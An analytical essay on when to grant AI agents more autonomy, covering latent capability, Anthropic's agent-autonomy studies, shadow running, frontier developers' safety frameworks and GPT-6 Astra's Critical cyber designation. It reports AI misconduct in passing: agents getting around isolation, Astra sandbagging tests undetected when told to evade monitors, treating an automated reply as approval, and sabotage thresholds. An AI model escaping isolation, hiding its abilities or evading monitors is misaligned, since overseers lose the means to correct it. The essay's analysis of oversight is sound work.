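In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people should deal with these risks mainly by limiting an AI system's power, meaning its ability to change its environment, rather than its capability. Even an extremely capable system can do little damage if it has few permissions and people can monitor it and shut it down. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to demand reliable performance in less important work before they trust a system with decisions that matter. They regard deception as an important engineering problem that developers can address during development and deployment.

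For the database, this would mean taking away the agent's permission to delete backups without trying to work out whether the agent would ever use it. This is good advice because it avoids the difficulty of measuring propensity, protects against honest mistakes and planted instructions as well as bad behaviour, and often has few drawbacks. AISI (2026) similarly concluded after the July incident that its test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

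Their expectation about less important work is more vulnerable to Bostrom's scenario, because a system that behaves well only while it has little power would pass every trial on such work. It also depends on the trials resembling the later work. The trouble with Mythos Preview, for instance, emerged only after its 24-hour review.

Like a sandbox, a limit on power works only if the system can't escape it. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents from one another, but 1,200 of them found a way around the isolation. Help Net Security reports AISI's warning that sandboxes and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. A company that follows Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore still find estimates of latent capability useful, but for checking its barriers. After removing the agent's permission to delete backups, the security officer could ask the engineer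 to build a copy of the whole system, tell the agent to delete the backups there any way it can, and see whether it succeeds.

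## Latent capability as a reason to grant more autonomy

The head of operations thinks the database agent could already do more than anyone lets it do. He argues for giving it more freedom because restricting an agent that can handle more wastes time and money, and because an agent can't show what it can handle until somebody lets it try.

### When a review isn't worth its cost

The argument from waste depends on how much good the restriction does. Suppose that reviewing one change takes $4 of the administrator's time, and that a serious error costs $2,000 to repair if it reaches the live database. If she catches a serious error in a proportion c of her reviews, each review saves $2,000 × c on average, so reviewing is worthwhile when

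c > 4/2,000 = 0.2%.

The errors she misses don't matter here, because they do the same damage with or without a review.

She has caught none in 300 reviews. By the rule of three, c could still reasonably be as high as 1%, in which case each review saves $20. It could also be 0.01%, in which case each review saves 20 cents, $3.80 less than it costs. She would need about 1,500 clean reviews to bring the upper bound down to 0.2%, which would take 30 weeks at ten a day. An agent can be much more reliable than a short record can show, and the company pays for reviews it may not need while the record grows.

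This calculation assumes that the agent would work just as carefully without review. It also leaves out the cost of delay, which can be larger than the cost of the administrator's time if customers are waiting for their records.

### How much autonomy people grant

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies how people use agents, based on millions of interactions from two sources. The first is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions, but only in one product. The second is Anthropic's public API, which lets other companies' software use Claude models. It covers thousands of customers, but the researchers could examine only single tool calls, which are actions such as running a command. Claude classified the data because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading it themselves.

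Anthropic measured how long each Claude Code turn lasted. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Experienced users were also more likely to let the agent run without approving any of its actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to newcomers checking each action beforehand and so rarely needing to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step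 in when something goes wrong.

Part of this may have other explanations. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some people may only have been changing a setting they never liked. People who had bad experiences may also have given up before their 750th session, leaving the more trusting users in the data.

Anthropic infers from two findings that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a deployment overhang. The first is that the longest turns grew smoothly across several model releases. If their length depended only on what the models could do, each release should have produced a jump. The second is that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

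### Does the overhang follow?

The smooth growth is reasonable evidence that new weights weren't the only cause. Improvements to Claude Code may have contributed. That would still fit Anthropic's conclusion, because a better scaffold brings out latent capability in an unchanged model. But capability could be the main cause without producing jumps, since people may take weeks to discover what a new model can do.

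A long turn isn't necessarily productive. About 17% of the interruptions Anthropic examined happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled. The models are unlikely to have become less capable, so the length of turns must depend partly on who is using the agent and what they want from it.

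The staff figures have a different weakness. Anthropic released new models during those months, so the agent may have improved, and its users may have noticed and intervened less. The autonomy they allowed would then have matched its capability. To show a gap between the two, Anthropic would need evidence that many of the remaining 3.3 interventions were unnecessary, which it might get by replaying the sessions without them.

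Anthropic also mentions METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two measures are not directly comparable and says in a footnote that it doesn't try to reason across them. In the main text, however, it says that together they suggest people give models less latitude than the models can handle.

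The footnote is the better guide to the gap, because METR measured how long a task would take a person, while Anthropic measured how long Claude ran. If Claude works seven times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn covers work that would take a person about five hours, and the gap disappears. METR's tests also had no interruptions and no real consequences.

The comparison also depends on the success rate, since the same model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. It would be as unsound as the first conclusion to infer from the 42-minute turn that people were already giving Claude too much autonomy, because the two figures are in different units. But a company that needs its agent to succeed four times out of five clearly has less unused autonomy to grant than one that can tolerate failure half the time.

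Even when an agent can do more than it does, restriction may not be the reason. Someone who asks for a one-line fix and gets it in 45 seconds hasn't held the agent back. People may also want to keep some decisions for themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Users who decide what to do may be wasting the agent's ability to plan, or they may just know what they want.

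The later study also suggests that better instructions, rather than fewer approvals, could bring out some of Claude's unused capability. Claude typically took about five actions per prompt from a novice and about 12 per prompt from an expert. Expertise meant knowledge of the task, so an accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert on a script for reconciling accounts. Anthropic could verify success, for example from passing tests, in 15% of novices' sessions and in 28% to 33% of sessions with users of at least intermediate skill, after adjusting for differences in the type and value of the work. However, Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

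### How much could go wrong

The case for more autonomy is stronger when mistakes are easy to undo. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls from its public API, most actions were low-risk, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Requiring a person to approve every action would use a lot of attention on reversible ones, and Anthropic argues that such rules would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

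But 0.8% is an average over very different agents. Some may never do anything irreversible, while an agent that writes to customers may do so constantly. If the database agent made 50 changes a day and matched the average, it would do something irreversible about twice a week. Software engineering also accounted for nearly half of the calls. Programmers can often find mistakes by running tests, but checking an answer in law or medicine can take as much expertise as producing it.

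Claude had to classify each call from its immediate context, and it couldn't always tell real actions from simulated ones. It judged that 73% of calls had a person involved in some way, but Anthropic's checks found that it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. So people may have granted more autonomy than the figures suggest, which would make the overhang smaller. But some customers may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

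Granting an agent more autonomy is also less risky if it asks for help when it is unsure. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Anthropic trains Claude to do this, but acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop when it should.

Some people probably supervise Claude more closely than they need to, since many of those who keep using it relax their supervision. The size of the overhang is unclear. Anthropic earns more when customers use its agents more, as do other companies making similar claims. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also argue that models can already do more than people ask of them. Anthropic's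 data cover only its own models, most of the detailed findings come from one product, and nobody outside the company can check the transcripts.

### An agent can't show what it may not try

The second argument would matter even without an overhang. If the company requires a record of unreviewed merges before allowing any, it will never allow any. Waymo faced the same problem, because it could not build a record of driverless miles before driving without a driver.

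Review can also hide how an agent handles its own mistakes. If the administrator corrects a bad merge before it takes effect, she doesn't learn whether the agent would have noticed and reversed it. An agent that repairs its errors and one that ignores them could end up with the same record.

This is a good objection to a rule that counts only past performance under the conditions the company is considering. But it doesn't show that the company should grant more autonomy, because an agent can often try something on a copy of the database without having the authority to do it for real. The argument supports granting autonomy only if the company needs evidence it can't get any other way, or if being trusted would make the agent more trustworthy.

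### Trust that helps to create trustworthiness

People sometimes trust someone in the hope that being trusted will make that person more trustworthy. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, a term that goes back to Horsburgh's *The Ethics of Trust* (1960). In *Therapeutic trust* (2022), J. Adam Carter imagines someone who needs a house-sitter for the weekend and can choose between a reliable friend and a 16-year-old nephew with no record of responsibility. She might choose the nephew in the hope that he will become more trustworthy.

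Hertzberg's *On Being Trusted* takes an example from Luis Buñuel's film *Los olvidados*. The principal of a reform school gives Pedro, a boy from a street gang, a 50-peso note and sends him on an errand. Pedro could easily run away with the money, and his past gives the principal good reason to expect it. But he takes the errand seriously, apparently because no stranger has trusted him before. The trust changes what Pedro wants to do, but it doesn't make him strong enough to keep the money. A member of his old gang robs him, and he is too ashamed to go back.

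Philosophers dispute whether such trust can be rational. Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, accepts that trusting can be useful, for instance by building the other person's self-esteem. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that usefulness is no evidence that the person is trustworthy, and that full trust requires believing that he is. On this view, the nephew could fairly complain that his aunt doesn't really trust him. Carter replies that he could just as fairly thank her for trusting him despite her doubts.

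Victoria McGeer's *Trust, hope and empowerment* (2008) argues that it can be rational to trust someone more than the available evidence supports, because the hope that he will live up to that trust can inspire him to do so. Suppose an aunt wants at least a 75% chance that her nephew will look after her house properly. She thinks the chance is 60% if she telephones every few hours to check on him, and 80% if she gives him the keys and doesn't check. His past gives her little reason for confidence, but the relevant probability is how likely he is to do well if she trusts him, and that is high enough.

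The method can easily fail. McGeer's critics and supporters can agree that the nephew has to care about the trust, and McLeod (2015), in *Notes to Trust*, mentions the danger that people will refuse to live up to trust they recognise as manipulation. Carter adds that the person must be open to building trust with the particular person offering it. A babysitter with a grudge against the parents may look after the children well without coming to trust the parents more. The task must also be the right difficulty. Looking after a small cactus for a weekend would not help a teenager develop, while a teenager given an enormous responsibility would probably fail.

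### Could trust improve a model?

Therapeutic trust works by changing the person who is trusted, but ordinary use doesn't change a model's weights. If the company lets its agent merge code without review for a week, the weights will be the same the following Monday. The agent may keep notes about the week in its memory, but a new copy without those notes will be the same as the agent was before that week.

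Being trusted could still affect an agent while it works, because what it reads influences what it does. The company might tell it, "We have stopped checking your changes because we trust you." The expression of trust might make the agent more careful, but learning that nobody is checking might make it less careful, since Apollo Research found that models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being tested.

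An evaluator could separate the effect of expressing trust in an agent from the effect of telling it that a person will review its work. The evaluator would run copies of the agent on the same simulated tasks with four different messages. Each message would either express trust or not, and either mention the review or not. The evaluator could then count how often the agent skipped a check or hid a mistake under each message. A company could run this test before it gives up any control over its agent.

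If the expression of trust did help, it would have worked as a prompt that brought out a tendency the model already had. The company might then get the benefit and keep its safeguards. Carter argues that someone who lends a teenager a car can buy extra insurance and still trust the teenager, because the insurance only limits the damage if something goes wrong. A nightly database backup limits damage in much the same way.

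Lasting change in an agent requires training. A developer could train an agent's successor on logs of the agent's unreviewed work, so granting autonomy now could lead to a more reliable agent later. The result resembles that of therapeutic trust, but the improvement comes from the data, and reviewed or simulated work might supply data that is nearly as good. Training also produces a system with new weights, so the added reliability is an attainable capability of the old agent and not a reason to trust that agent today.

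Hertzberg would reject the comparison because he holds that people can trust only human beings, since only human beings can betray them, and that they merely rely on tools. A company can measure whether an agent behaves better under one message than another without settling this question. Without that measurement, it has no grounds for assuming that an agent will meet higher expectations as Pedro did.

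Supervisors sometimes improve with practice too. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupted it more often, and Anthropic suggests they may have developed better instincts for when to step in. An administrator who approves every change in advance gets little practice at noticing when an agent has gone wrong halfway through a job. Giving the agent some freedom could therefore make her a better supervisor, even if the agent doesn't improve.

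### Practice without permission

In shadow running, an agent receives real requests and decides what to do, but the software only records its decisions while people carry on doing the work. The company could use shadow running for merges of customer records.

1. Send every request to both the agent and the administrator, without showing either one the other's decision.
2. Carry out only the administrator's decision.
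3. Give a second person all the cases in which the two decisions differ, without saying which decision is whose, and ask which is right.
4. Have the same person check a random sample of the cases in which they agree, because both could be wrong.

If the agent and the administrator agree on 950 of 1,000 requests, the second person has only 50 disagreements to read. Suppose the agent was wrong in 10 of them, the administrator was wrong in 25, and either decision would have been acceptable in the rest. The company would have found errors by the administrator that ordinary review would never have revealed, and it could judge the agent against the administrator's record, which is a fairer standard than perfection.

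Shadow running works well for separate decisions like these, but less well for long jobs. Once the administrator does something the agent wouldn't have done, the agent faces a situation it wouldn't have created. If they agree on each step 95% of the time, independently, the chance that they are still on the same path after 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The recording also can't show what would have followed from the agent's choice, such as how a customer would have replied if the agent had emailed to ask which address was current.

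In a simulation, the agent's actions do take effect, but only on a copy. The engineer can watch the agent make a mistake in an upgrade and see whether it recovers. She can also repeat the upgrade hundreds of times with a full disk or a lost connection, problems that might happen once in ten years on the real system. However, she can simulate only the problems she has thought of, and the agent may notice that the database has no live customers. Shadow running uses real requests, so it is better at revealing problems nobody expected, although an agent might still notice that its decisions never take effect.

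Neither method directly shows how the agent behaves when it makes real changes that nobody checks, but both can reveal that it isn't capable enough, before it has a chance to do damage.

Shadow running also doesn't reduce waste while it lasts, because the administrator still does all the work. At 20 merges a day, it would take 150 working days to collect the 3,000 error-free merges needed to support a claim that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. The company already knows how most of last year's requests turned out, so it could save time by giving the agent those instead. The engineer would have to restore the database to its state on the day of each request, because otherwise the agent could find the right answer in later records.

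## What safety policies and regulations measure

By the time a company considers letting its agent work without review, the developer of the underlying model has already tested it for dangerous abilities and chosen output filters, rules about who may use it, and protection against theft of its weights. The largest developers publish their policies for these decisions. The policies are based mainly on latent capabilities, and only on harmful ones.

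### Four sets of thresholds

The main thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are Critical Capability Levels. A model that reaches one could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if Google did nothing to prevent that harm. For example, a model reaches the level for cyberattacks if it gives attackers enough extra help to increase expected harm on a severe scale.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks associated with a model at the High level before releasing it. A model at the Critical level also needs sufficient safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

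Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, has one threshold for sabotage by misaligned AI systems, one for automated research, and two for chemical and biological weapons.

Developers sign the European Union's code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter leaves each developer to define its own risk tiers, mainly by capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has tiers for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI (2026) published this framework to explain how its practices fit the code and a Californian law, but still treats the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation. The European rules therefore depend a good deal on the companies' own thresholds.

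| Rules | How much elicitation | Margin for error or later improvement | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant effort, but no fixed amount | No fixed buffer, though one threshold counts expected progress | Its reasoning about each risk, in regular public reports |
| OpenAI | Enough to match what an attacker could get from the model | Treats test results as a lower bound | That safeguards make the risk of severe harm small enough |
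| Google DeepMind | The scaffolds, computing time and other aids that people are likely to use | Alert thresholds meant to trigger before a model reaches the critical level | Nothing more below the lowest level; a safety case at the critical level |
| EU code | Enough to match people likely to misuse the model | A safety margin for underestimates and later improvement | That the risks are acceptable before it goes ahead |

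A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model below every critical level counts as acceptable because it shouldn't have the abilities needed to contribute much to a disaster. Once a model reaches a critical level, Google must make the case that its safeguards are good enough.

Some thresholds depend on demonstrated effects rather than latent capability. Google DeepMind has two thresholds for AI research. A model reaches the lower one only if people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the higher one if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

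Google considers its experience using its models for AI research good evidence of what they can do in that field, because it doesn't expect anyone to work much harder than it does at using them that way. Tests of a model's ability to help with a weapon need to be conservative, because attackers might work much harder than Google's evaluators to bring that ability out. A track record is a better guide to latent capability when the people who produced it were trying to get as much as they could out of the system.

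### Margins that nobody could measure

Early guidance was more specific about elicitation and safety margins. METR's 2024 protocol for testing autonomous abilities advised evaluators to separate failures that a little more work might fix, such as refusals, from failures that reflected a real limit. It also recommended adding a safety margin for abilities that later improvements might bring out.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for spending 1% of computing power on elicitation and for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods. The buffer means that a model must be far enough below a threshold that one with six times the effective compute would still fall short. If a developer repeats its tests each time effective compute grows fourfold, no model should cross the threshold between tests.

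Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024, saying that specific methods could soon go out of date and that the science of evaluation couldn't yet support confident predictions about the right buffer. In its review of the first year, on a page it still maintains (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic admits that tests in one area weren't explicitly designed to establish the buffer. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

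The change was reasonable, because a number that nobody can measure gives false comfort. But outsiders could at least have asked whether Anthropic had met the old requirements, and "significant effort" is much harder to check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies and finds that only seven cover elicitation.

### Showing that a model can, and failing to show that it can't

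A single success on a copy of the system shows that the database agent can delete the backups. Failures may only reflect poor elicitation, so ruling the ability out requires an argument that all the attempts the engineer didn't make would have failed too.

Suppose a developer's threshold is the ability to break into at least 10 of 20 test systems, and it tests three models.

- The first breaks into 12, so it has crossed the threshold.
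- The second breaks into two, and the evaluators have good reason to think that better elicitation would add three at most. They can rule out the threshold.
- The third breaks into eight, and better elicitation might add four. The evaluators can't show that it has crossed the threshold or rule it out.

The burden of proof affects only the third model. A developer that restricts a model only once it has crossed the threshold will treat the third model like the second, while a developer that restricts every model unless it can rule out a crossing will treat it like the first.

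Two current thresholds include this uncertainty in their definitions. A model reaches Google DeepMind's early threshold for misalignment if it is aware enough of its situation, and good enough at evading basic oversight, that Google can't rule out its "significantly undermining human control". A model meets Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

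Ruling out dangerous abilities has become harder as models have improved. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the lower of its two AI research thresholds at the time, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. But it said that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. It had already promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold.

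Models that can hide their abilities would make the problem worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade its monitors, could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors detecting it. This weakens any argument that a similar model is safe because it failed a test, though it isn't evidence that Astra underperforms by choice, since OpenAI had told it to. A success is more reliable evidence than a failure, because a model that breaks into a system must be able to do so.

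### Astra's 25 days under suspicion

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It based this on preliminary tests from the previous few days and on expert opinion. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model can reach the Critical level in two ways. It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help. Or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

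OpenAI immediately paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and started monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes further delays, which were also a response to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

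Meanwhile OpenAI collected better evidence, which its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed ones. During that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also escaped the protections of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level.

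The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the Critical level. OpenAI began applying such safeguards 25 days before it concluded that Astra had reached that level, so in that period the burden of proof was on anyone who thought the model wasn't dangerous. OpenAI treats individual alarms similarly. If its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

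OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the designation. It had concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk sufficiently, and it limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In tests of whether it could be tricked into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An 8.5% failure rate would be worrying if refusals were the only protection, but OpenAI also uses filters and monitoring.

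### One threshold crossed and the next ruled out

In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the first of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not the second.

A model reaches the first threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The second threshold concerns new weapons that could be at least as harmful as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds.

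The negative finding is harder to support, because it is a claim about what a team with millions of dollars could get from the model using methods the evaluators may not have tried. But the second threshold requires the model to replace a specialist through the whole process. Evaluators could show that the model doesn't meet it by finding one essential stage where the model reliably fails, as long as they are confident that better elicitation wouldn't fix the failure.

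This line makes only a limited difference to Anthropic's own commitments. At the first threshold, Anthropic's plan calls for misuse filters, access controls and protection for the model's weights. At the second, it extends protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses. Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including security that could stop well-resourced attackers, but doesn't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

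### A threshold met by models that don't exist yet

Anthropic's threshold for automated research can also depend on attainable capability. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI doing the research.

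Suppose that more computing power and better algorithms normally increase the effective scale of training ninefold in a year, and so 81-fold (9 × 9) in two years. If the rate of progress doubles, the 81-fold increase happens in one year. Making researchers twice as productive might not be enough to double the rate, because doubling the work that goes into research doesn't necessarily double its results.

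On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic judged with some uncertainty that this model hadn't met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card's judgment is about a single model, while the filing is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

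Attainable capability can be a good reason to prepare safeguards, even though it is a poor reason to trust an agent today. Better security takes months to build, so a developer that waited for proof of the capability might be too late. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic acknowledged it had sometimes failed to recognise a significant acceleration immediately.

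It is less clear what the determination requires Anthropic to do. The company must get an outside review when a risk report covering a model that has crossed this threshold leaves out important information. If only future models are expected to cross it, that duty may not apply yet.

### Developers judging their own models

The most obvious criticism is that developers decide whether their own models are dangerous, although they lose money if the answer is yes. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a Substack commentary, welcomes the latest revision but says the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that it is very unclear how much assurance OpenAI's safeguards against misuse would have to provide.

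Anthropic largely accepts the criticism. It says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. For now, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and outside reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to an independent assessment by METR. The following month METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Google DeepMind involves outside experts when it considers this appropriate. OpenAI said in August that it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra.

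These replies help, but a reviewer may only be able to advise a company, not stop it. The evidence that developers distort their findings is also mixed. OpenAI gave Astra its most severe rating, and Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold in the same month it sold shares to the public.

### The cost of being careful

A precautionary classification can have drawbacks even when it is correct. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may also wrongly flag customers' legitimate activity, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI says it expects more friction at launch than it ultimately wants and will adjust the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

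How much a precaution burdens a model's users depends heavily on how long the uncertainty lasts. OpenAI took 25 days to find direct evidence that its suspicion about Astra was right, but a single case can't show how often such suspicions will be wrong. If a developer can never rule an ability out, a temporary precaution becomes permanent, and so does the burden on users. Google DeepMind takes such drawbacks into account. It recommends only moderate security for models at its critical cyber level, partly because defenders can adapt to a stolen model and stricter measures would hold back innovation.

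### Rules that change

Developers can also rewrite policies that become inconvenient. OpenAI used to say it would not release any model above "medium" risk. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released something similar.

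Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risks from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this with commitments that depend partly on other developers. For example, if Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that has crossed the research threshold, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained or no longer believes its lead is significant. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a blog post on thezvi, lists the loss of the unilateral commitment among complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company.

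Anthropic replies that if it alone paused, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development. It adds that it remains free to pause and would strongly consider doing so. The argument may be sound, but any developer could make it, and if all of them did, nobody would pause.

Some revisions are easier to defend. Anthropic revised its research threshold in April and July 2026 because it had found dramatic acceleration hard to define. The July version clarified that steady or slowing progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic announced four months later that it had met this narrower version, so the change did little to help it avoid the threshold, even if a suspicious reader might think that was the aim.

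### How much an agent may do

The company can't use any of these thresholds to decide whether its agent may merge customer records without review. When a model crosses one, the developer has to strengthen its safeguards, protect the weights or limit access. The security officer can learn something from this about what the model could do if someone misused it, but the head of operations learns almost nothing, because the policies have no threshold for when a model is competent enough to need less supervision.

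Anthropic's policy once had an autonomy threshold for a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own. In October 2024 Anthropic turned it into a checkpoint that would only prompt further testing, because it no longer thought stronger safeguards were necessary for the abilities it had originally considered. Even the original threshold measured what a model could do by itself, not what people should permit it to do.

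The policy now treats the autonomy people grant a system mainly as a source of risk. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Giving a system more access can therefore bring it closer to the threshold, even if its weights don't change. The developer would then need a stronger argument that the system won't commit sabotage. That argument could draw on monitoring, limits on the system's ability, or evidence about its propensities.

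Some safeguards directly affect approval. If Astra's monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the user may have to review the action. A task running through OpenAI's API stops instead, which could leave a database upgrade half finished. The monitor interrupts tasks based on how suspicious an action looks, whereas the administrator decides about merges based on how well the agent does them.

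The developers have begun to control their own use of new models in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from isolated research to work inside the company, and another before public release. (Rules that let an agent's owner extend its permissions step by step are a separate matter.)

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation and steps that Anthropic is taking voluntarily. One of these steps is a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, The Straits Times reports, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Like an age limit, the wait applies however well the model has done in its tests.

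## Granting autonomy in stages with two tests

Developers' policies leave the company to decide which work its database agent may do without approval, and what should limit the damage if that decision is wrong. The company could base each decision on a different kind of evidence.

- **Reliability test.** An agent may do a task alone once its track record on that task supports a low enough error rate.
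- **Harm test.** The company estimates the most damage the agent could do with its access, including through abilities it has never shown. It then adds limits and safeguards until it could bear that damage.

Under this rule, the head of operations can't get permission for the agent by arguing that it might do better with a better testing tool. The security officer can't block postcode corrections because the agent might be able to delete the backups, but can insist on removing its access to the backups first.

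### A low estimate of usefulness and a high estimate of harm

The test for useful work deliberately uses the low end of an uncertain estimate, and the test for harm uses the high end. The engineer's trials suggested that the agent completes between 62% and 80% of upgrades. If the company plans on 62%, it may end up paying for supervision it didn't need, but if it plans on 80%, it may end up with broken databases. For harm, overestimating what the agent could do to the backups leads to an unnecessary lock, while underestimating it may lead to losing the backups. This partly answers the critic who asked why a hidden ability to do good should face a stricter standard of proof than a hidden ability to do harm.

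Unfortunately, testing gives only a lower bound on what the agent could do. A limit on the agent's access can supply the missing upper bound. If the agent can make at most m changes a day, somebody would notice a disaster within d days, and no single change can cost more than L, then the loss is at most

m × d × L.

With 50 changes a day, a check every seven days and $2,000 for each bad change, the company could lose at most $700,000. A daily check would lower this to $100,000. The calculation doesn't include the agent's ability, so the company can work out the bound without knowing everything the agent could do. But the bound fails if the agent can raise its own quota or alter the log, and the company has to estimate latent capability to judge whether the agent can do either.

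### Certificates and pass marks

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose autonomy certificates, which would cap an agent's level of autonomy. An independent body would issue the certificates to developers. Other developers and agents could consult them before relying on the agent, so a buyer would not have to depend on the supplier's claims alone.

However, the "user" in their framework can be another AI agent, so an agent certified to work under an approver might have software as its approver. This would resemble the case of GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes treated an automated reply as permission. A certificate would protect people better if it specified when the approver must be human.

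Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose a certificate that also covers access. It specifies the actions the agent may take, the subjects it may deal with, the conditions it must never break and the regulations that apply, and it assigns one of four levels of autonomy. At the first level, the agent only makes suggestions. At the second, it proposes a plan for a person to approve. At the third, it acts within set boundaries and asks for help when its confidence is low. At the fourth, it acts alone within the boundaries and reports afterwards.

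Each higher level requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark. If level j is above level i, then

nⱼ > nᵢ and θⱼ > θᵢ,

where n is the number of scenarios and θ is the pass mark. Tuan and Sanyal present this as a design requirement, not something they have proved, and leave the numbers to engineers.

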